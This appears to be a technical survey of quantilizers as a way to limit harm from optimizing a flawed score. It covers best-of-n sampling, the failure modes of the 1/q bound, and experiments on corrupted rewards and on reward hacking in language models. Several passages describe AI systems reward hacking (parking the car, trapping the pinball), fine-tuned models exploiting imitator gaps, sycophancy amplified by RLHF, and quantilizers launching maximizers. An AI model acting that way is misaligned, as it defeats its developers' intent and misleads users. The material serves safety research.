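A quantilizer with q = 1/n draws evenly from ranks between 1 − 1/n and 1, so its average rank is the midpoint, 1 − 1/(2n). The best of n draws from the base distribution has an average rank of n/(n + 1). For n = 10, the quantilizer averages 0.95 and best-of-n averages 0.909. Each average is also a win rate, the chance of scoring higher than a fresh draw from the base distribution. Beirami and colleagues explain the best-of-n win rate by counting the fresh draw as one of n + 1 draws. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh draw wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

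Best-of-n needs 19 draws to match the quantilizer's average rank of 0.95, which raises its limit on harm from 10 to 19 times the expected harm under the base distribution. In general, matching a quantilizer with q = 1/n takes 2n − 1 draws, so the limit nearly doubles.

One way to approximate a quantilizer more closely is to draw more actions, N in total, and pick at random from the best fraction q of them. On average, an action a appears Nγ(a) times among the N draws, and each copy has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being picked. The chance of taking the action is therefore at most γ(a)/q, the same cap as before. Increasing N leaves this cap unchanged and brings the average rank closer to that of the true quantilizer.

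| Method | Average rank | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 draws | 0.9091 | 10 |
| Random pick from the best 10 of 100 | 0.9455 | 10 |
| Random pick from the best 100 of 1,000 | 0.9496 | 10 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 |

Another method, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, is to keep drawing until an action scores above a fixed threshold. If a single draw passes the threshold with probability w, this method takes each passing action with 1/w times its base probability, so it is a quantilizer with q = w. It needs 1/w draws on average, so it achieves the full 0.95 with an average of ten draws. However, someone has to know in advance which threshold a tenth of draws will pass.

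Even so, Beirami and colleagues favor best-of-n over rewind-and-repeat in one respect, because they measure closeness to the base distribution differently. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which a chooser multiplies the probability of the action it takes. When there are many actions, each unlikely, the divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.40 for n = 10. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = 0.246 and a win rate of 0.877, compared with 0.909 for best-of-10. Gui and colleagues prove that at any given divergence, the win rate of best-of-n is within one percentage point of the highest possible.

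KL divergence is a reasonable measure of how much a language model's general behavior has changed, and standard methods of training on human feedback penalize it. But it is an average, so it can stay small even if one rare action becomes far more likely. Suppose a chooser takes X with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the base distribution. Its divergence is about 1.06, less than the 1.40 of best-of-10, yet it takes X 100,000 times as often as under the base distribution. Its expected hidden harm is 10,000, compared with at most 1 for best-of-10 or a quantilizer with q = 0.1. A guarantee against unknown harms requires a limit on how many times more likely any action can become than under the base distribution, and the quantilizer is the best choice under that limit.

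All these sampling methods require a lot of computation when q is small. Finding an action in the top millionth of the base distribution takes about a million draws, and the system must score each one. A system could search for such an action directly, but it might then select actions that the base distribution would almost never produce, which brings back the original problem. Training a system to behave like a quantilizer without all the draws would avoid this computation, but the participant in the Forethought discussion thinks how to do that is an open problem.

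## When the quantilizer's limit on harm fails, and what tests have shown

The 1/q limit on a quantilizer's expected harm is a theorem, so it fails only where one of its assumptions is false. The theorem assumes that hidden effects are never beneficial and that the quantilizer makes a single decision. The limit also protects people only if actions drawn from the base distribution cause little harm on average.

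### Hidden effects that are benefits

The limit of 1/q times the base distribution's average harm can fail when that average counts hidden benefits against hidden harms. Suppose action C on the five-action menu causes 50 units of hidden harm and E brings 50 units of hidden benefit. With equal base probabilities, the average hidden effect is zero, so the calculated limit is zero at any q. But a quantilizer with q = 0.2 always takes C and loses 50 units. At q = 0.8, it drops only E and loses 12.5 units on average.

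The proof fails where it multiplies p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q by the cost c(a). A hidden benefit is a negative cost, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. The possible loss is unlimited, because both effects could be 50 million instead of 50 and the average would still be zero. Carey proves that every chooser has this problem unless it copies the base distribution exactly. Any other chooser takes some action more often than the base distribution and another less often, so an opponent can attach a huge harm to the first action and a matching benefit to the second.

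A guarantee is still possible if hidden benefits have a known maximum b. Measure each action's hidden effect as a shortfall from b, which is never negative. If the base distribution's average hidden cost is k, its average shortfall is k + b, so the quantilizer's is at most (k + b)/q. Subtracting b again gives the most hidden cost to expect:

(k + (1 − q)b)/q.

With k = 0, b = 50 and q = 0.2, the loss is at most 200. The quantilizer would lose that much if C did 200 units of harm and the other four actions each brought 50 units of benefit. Knowing the average size of the hidden effects, good or bad, also helps. In the example this average is 20, and because a size is never negative, the original proof limits the loss to 20/0.2 = 100.

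Carey also considers the reverse case, where hidden harms have a maximum and hidden benefits do not. Either maximizing or copying the base distribution then gives the best guarantee. A quantilizer ignores the lowest-scoring actions, so in the worst case it misses all the hidden benefits and every action it takes does the maximum harm. A maximizer faces the same maximum harm but gets more utility. If no action on the menu can do more than 3 units of hidden harm, the maximizer gets at least 6.85 − 3 = 3.85. Copying the base distribution guarantees 4.79 − k, which is better if k is below 0.94.

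Which case is realistic depends on the task. An AI system that acts freely in the world can have distant effects of either kind, and nobody could say the most they could amount to. The quantilizer is better suited to narrower tasks, where people seldom do a lot of good by accident and the system only needs to do somewhat better than they do.

### A base distribution that is safe on average

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares a trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Picking at random is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-looking apples, which may include the rotten one. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

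To set q, a designer would divide the base distribution's average hidden cost by the highest expected cost they will accept. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how to estimate that average, or even find a trustworthy distribution. The average is hard to estimate because rare events can account for nearly all of it. When action X is available, the entire average cost of 0.1 comes from X, which has a base probability of one in a million. Someone who watched 10,000 decisions would have a 99 percent chance of never seeing X and therefore estimating the average hidden cost as zero.

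*Embedded Agency* also cautions that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes X once in 10,000 decisions on average, so X would not appear in about 90 percent of 1,000-decision tests. The higher scores show up immediately, so developers would always be tempted to lower q a little further.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan, predicts that quantilizers will perform significantly worse than other systems because they restrict planning and action everywhere, not just where there is danger. It therefore concludes that their safety benefit is unlikely to justify the lost performance.

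How much performance suffers depends on the task. If people would solve a problem only once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to solve it reliably, and the limit then allows a billion times the base distribution's harm. Quantilization is more useful for tasks that people sometimes do well.

### When the base distribution is a learned imitation

Nobody can write down how likely a person is to take every possible action, so in practice the base distribution would probably be a model trained to predict people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why such a model may be unsafe even if the people are safe. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor must give some probability to actions the people would never take, because its training data doesn't rule them out.

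Their proof concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then do whatever earns the most reward. Until the event happens, this hypothesis fits the data exactly as well as the hypothesis that people always behave normally, so the data cannot reduce its relative weight. That weight depends only on the length of the extra instructions. If they take 20 bits, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the normal one.

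Cohen and colleagues conclude that after such an event, an agent can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator in KL divergence. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. They call quantilization a closely related approach, and the argument carries over to a quantilizer that draws whole plans. If the imitator gives reward-maximizing plans a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q set to that value may draw only those plans. The 1/q limit still holds relative to the imitator, but it doesn't limit harm relative to the people being imitated, who might never carry out such a plan.

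To test whether the theory matters in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mixtral-8x7B by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The original model seldom ruled out simple behaviors, and the fine-tuned model exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but so far it exists only in theory.

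### Decisions with many steps

Long tasks involve many decisions, and quantilizing each of them separately can multiply the harm at every step. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, and the base distribution makes each one with probability 0.5. It then makes all ten with probability 1/1,024. If each of these choices makes up the top half of the options at its step, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes all ten every time. Over T steps, expected harm can grow by a factor of

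(1/q)^T.

A quantilizer that draws a whole plan from the best half of plans can at most double the chance of the disaster, to 1/512. A quantilizer that chooses one step at a time would need q = 0.933 at each step to give the same guarantee, so it could discard only the worst 6.7 percent of options.

The factors multiply only if earlier choices affect later harm. If the decisions are separate, their expected harms add up, and the total is at most 1/q times the total expected under the base distribution.

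Choosing the better of two complete answers from a language model at most doubles the probability of any answer. But an AI agent built on that model that chooses the better of two options for each of 20 actions in a row could make some sequence of actions about a million times as likely.

Drawing whole plans is hard because each plan has to cover every situation that may arise and be scored in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) also note that if there are many ways to reach one situation that the score wrongly rates highly, most of the best-scoring plans may exploit that error. Picking among them at random then gives no protection. In terms of the 1/q limit, the problem is that the base distribution already reaches that situation too often. Everitt and colleagues define an agent that spreads its draw over plans that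 earn their reward in different situations, but they consider it impractical to build.

### Successors that do not quantilize

A quantilizer might also build or modify AI systems. *Embedded Agency* observes that a quantilizer has no special reason to make those systems quantilizers too. The quantilizer ranks plans by expected utility, and a plan that launches a maximizer will often rank higher than one that launches another quantilizer.

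A quantilizer is unlikely to launch a maximizer only if such launches are rare enough under the base distribution, but programmers run optimizing software all the time. If 1 percent of the plans in the base distribution launch a powerful maximizer and those plans score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 launches one every time.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a short output?

Some critics see a quantilizer as merely a maximizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output. With q = 1/1,024, that is 10 bits, enough to pick one item from a list of 1,024. If a random number generator fills the list with plans from the base distribution, the list has a 63 percent chance of containing a plan from the top 1/1,024. Three more bits, for a list of 8,192, raise that chance to 99.97 percent. A maximizer that picks from the list therefore does about as well as the quantilizer.

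The argument also works in reverse. In a distribution that favors short descriptions, a plan that takes 10 bits to describe has a probability of roughly 1/1,024, so a quantilizer that uses this distribution with a similar q does about as well as the best 10-bit plan. Researchers had already judged restricting an AI system's output to be unsatisfactory as a safety measure, so the critics conclude that quantilizers are unsatisfactory too.

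But the equivalence concerns performance, and the limit on harm carries over only if the items on the list are drawn at random from the base distribution. Picking the best of 1,024 fresh draws is best-of-n sampling, which multiplies expected harm by at most 1,024. Such a list includes X about one time in a thousand. If the list instead contains the shortest programs, X may always be on it, in which case the maximizer always picks X. There is also no reason to trust a distribution that favors short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on short descriptions existing for policies that earn nearly the maximum reward.

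### Power-seeking

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilizers in its main result. Its simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die immediately or survive and get either a cherry or an apple. A maximizer survives in four of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

A quantilizer with q = 2/3 and equal base probabilities picks one of the two best outcomes at random. It always survives in the two assignments where death is worst and survives half the time in the other four. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two assignments and less likely in none.

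In general, suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, as the two fruits contain two copies of death. The theorem considers every way to rearrange any given utility function's utilities among the outcomes. At least n times as many of these rearrangements make a quantilizer favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. The paper calls this a tendency to seek power because staying alive and gaining resources usually keep more outcomes within reach.

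The theorem assumes that the base distribution gives every option the same probability. With q = 1, the quantilizer in the example survives with probability 2/3 whatever the utilities are, because it survives in two of the three outcomes. Taylor's proposal instead uses a base distribution that people trust. If that distribution rarely leads to seizing power, a single draw from its top fraction rarely does either, unless q is very small. Counting rearrangements also does not show how likely designers are to choose a utility function that rewards power.

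### Tests with corrupted rewards, 2017

Everitt and colleagues studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. It sets a cut-off on the reward instead of fixing the share q, and its base distribution gives all states the same probability.

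Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let s be the share of states with a wrong reward, and assume that at least a share 1 − δ of the states show a reward of δ or more. In the worst case, all the wrong states are among these and are worth nothing. The agent picks one of them with probability at most s/(1 − δ), so its average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − s/(1 − δ)).

The best cut-off is δ = 1 − √s, where s is the fraction of states in which the observed reward is wrong. It guarantees the agent a reward of at least (1 − √s)² out of a possible 1, which is about 0.94 when s is 0.1 percent. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can get almost nothing. The result assumes that high rewards are common and that the agent can reach any state and stay there.

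Everitt and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1. They compared a quantilizer with two standard learning methods, Q-learning and softmax Q-learning. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
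|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the worthless tile. The quantilizing agents did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because an agent that settles on one tile does either very well or very badly. Picking evenly among the goal tiles and the worthless tile would give about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The agents' results were close to these figures with two and four goal tiles, but lower with one. All three cut-offs allow the same tiles, so the agent's definition does not explain why it did so much worse at δ = 0.8 than at δ = 0.2.

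The simulations show the benefit of randomizing when good options outnumber bad ones. They are weaker evidence about realistic tasks, where an agent can't try every state first. Everitt and colleagues speculate that quantilizing would have helped in the boat race, where driving in circles scored only about 20 percent more than winning. An agent willing to give up that 20 percent could choose among many ways to win.

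### Tests with human demonstrations, 2019

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a score that differs from what the designer wants.

| Game | Score given to the system | Intended goal | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
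| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey built a quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate the highest-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations. Carey compared it with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning system that maximized the score. In each game, the maximizer got a high score but did badly at the intended goal. It parked the car on the right-hand hill, leaned the robot forward until it fell, and trapped the pinball.

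The quantilizers did better than the maximizer at the intended goal in all three games, but they rarely beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, while those with a larger q roughly matched it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Quantilization did best in Hopper, which the theory doesn't predict. Only Video Pinball has a guarantee, because it is the only one of the three games where the hidden effect can't be a benefit. Carey notes that the networks only approximate a quantilizer, because they learn from a sample of demonstrations and imitate it imperfectly. The amount of data may also matter, since the top 1 percent contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only about 4 in Video Pinball, which is very few to learn a game from.

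### Best-of-n sampling in language models

Newer evidence comes mostly from best-of-n sampling, which has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The score usually comes from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared these scores with scores from a "gold-standard" reward model that stood in for true quality. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that selecting too hard for a high score eventually lowered the gold score, in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

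An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this happens. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare answer has the highest score and the lowest quality. The table shows how several rules choose among these answers.

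| Chooser | Chance of the bad answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Best of 4 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Best of 100 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 0.40 |

Moderate selection improves quality by removing the mediocre answer, but strong selection mostly picks the bad one. The quantilizer also fails this way, giving the bad answer every time at q = 0.02.

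Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested best-of-n with small language models. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the scores misleading only for the top-scoring answers. Even when these were just the top 5 percent, a softer form of best-of-n, which sometimes picks answers below the top score, got about 10 percent more true reward than standard best-of-n once n reached about 50.

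A more realistic experiment used reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons between answers, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. The researchers then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose with n and then fell, and choosing the n at the peak avoided the loss. In others, the score conflicted with true quality throughout, and it was best to use the base model without any selection.

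Finding the peak requires some measurements of true quality, and it is easiest if there is only one turning point. Best-of-n has at most one if true quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that there is never more than one, whatever the true reward, but there can be more. If the true reward is 1 for answers ranked between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 for all others, best-of-n averages 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 40 and 0.63 at n = 1,000.

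Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze how far errors in the reward model limit any method of selection. They measure the error by its average square under the base model, ε². The other quantity that matters is coverage, the average factor by which a policy raises the probability of the answers it gives. For a quantilizer, coverage is at most 1/q. A standard inequality then limits the expected error in the score of its choice to

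ε/√q.

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.01, this limit is 1. If we know only that the average size of the error is 0.1, the limit is 0.1/0.01 = 10. The square-root limit also covers errors in both directions, so it still holds when some hidden effects are benefits. But it requires knowing the average squared error, which depends even more on rare, extreme cases than the average size does.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n gets worse beyond some value of n. They propose a method that avoids this by limiting coverage directly, however many answers the model generates. They compared the two on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. As the number of answers grew, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of the new method did not fall. The new method is not a quantilizer, but the result supports the main idea of quantilization, that a fixed limit on how far selection can go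 protects against a flawed score.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from each answer's score in proportion to the score's uncertainty, then picks the answer with the highest corrected score. A quantilizer could use the same corrected score, which would help with errors that the uncertainty estimate catches, and the 1/q limit would still apply to harm from the errors it misses.

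### Limiting how far training moves a model

Although a limit on KL divergence alone can leave one rare action far more likely, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows that the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning prevents this when the reward has a limited range. If the reward is either 0 or 1 and the penalty has weight β, the policy that balances the two best makes no output more than

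e^(1/β)

times as likely as under the base model. This has the same form as the quantilizer's 1/q. With β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. If the reward has no maximum, there is no such limit.

The same paper measured how much selection can achieve when the score is right. On 319 prompts for an image generator, a single image was correct 47.5 percent of the time from the base model and 65.5 percent of the time from the model trained by reinforcement learning. When a perfect judge picked the best of 16 base images, the result was correct 79.9 percent of the time, and with 32 images this rose to 84.6 percent. The best of about four base images matched a single image from the trained model. These figures bear on the quantilizer's upside because they show that a modest factor can bring large gains, but they don't test its protection against a flawed score.

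Even within such limits, a behavior that nobody rewarded can become more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that under a KL penalty, this happens exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with an exponential function of the reward. The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer. If 10 percent of the base model's answers flatter the user but 30 percent of the top tenth do, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 flatters three times as often as the base model.

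Whether stronger selection eventually does harm depends on how common very large errors in the score are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if large errors are common enough, optimizing the score can lower true quality. A quantilizer's highest-scoring answers may then be mostly errors, in which case lowering q makes the results worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds, in a different model, that a sufficiently capable maximizer of a flawed score causes a catastrophe unless the score contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. In that model, a suitably restricted system does better than one that ignores the score.

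Developers can also collect new human judgments and retrain the reward model between rounds of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this and found that a flawed score did less damage with each round, though the improvement leveled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the base model was the most robust approach but left less room for optimization. The same choice would arise for a quantilizer. If each round used the previous round's quantilizer as its base distribution, the factors would multiply, and three rounds with q = 0.1 could make an action 1,000 times as likely. Restarting from the original base distribution would keep the factor at 10.
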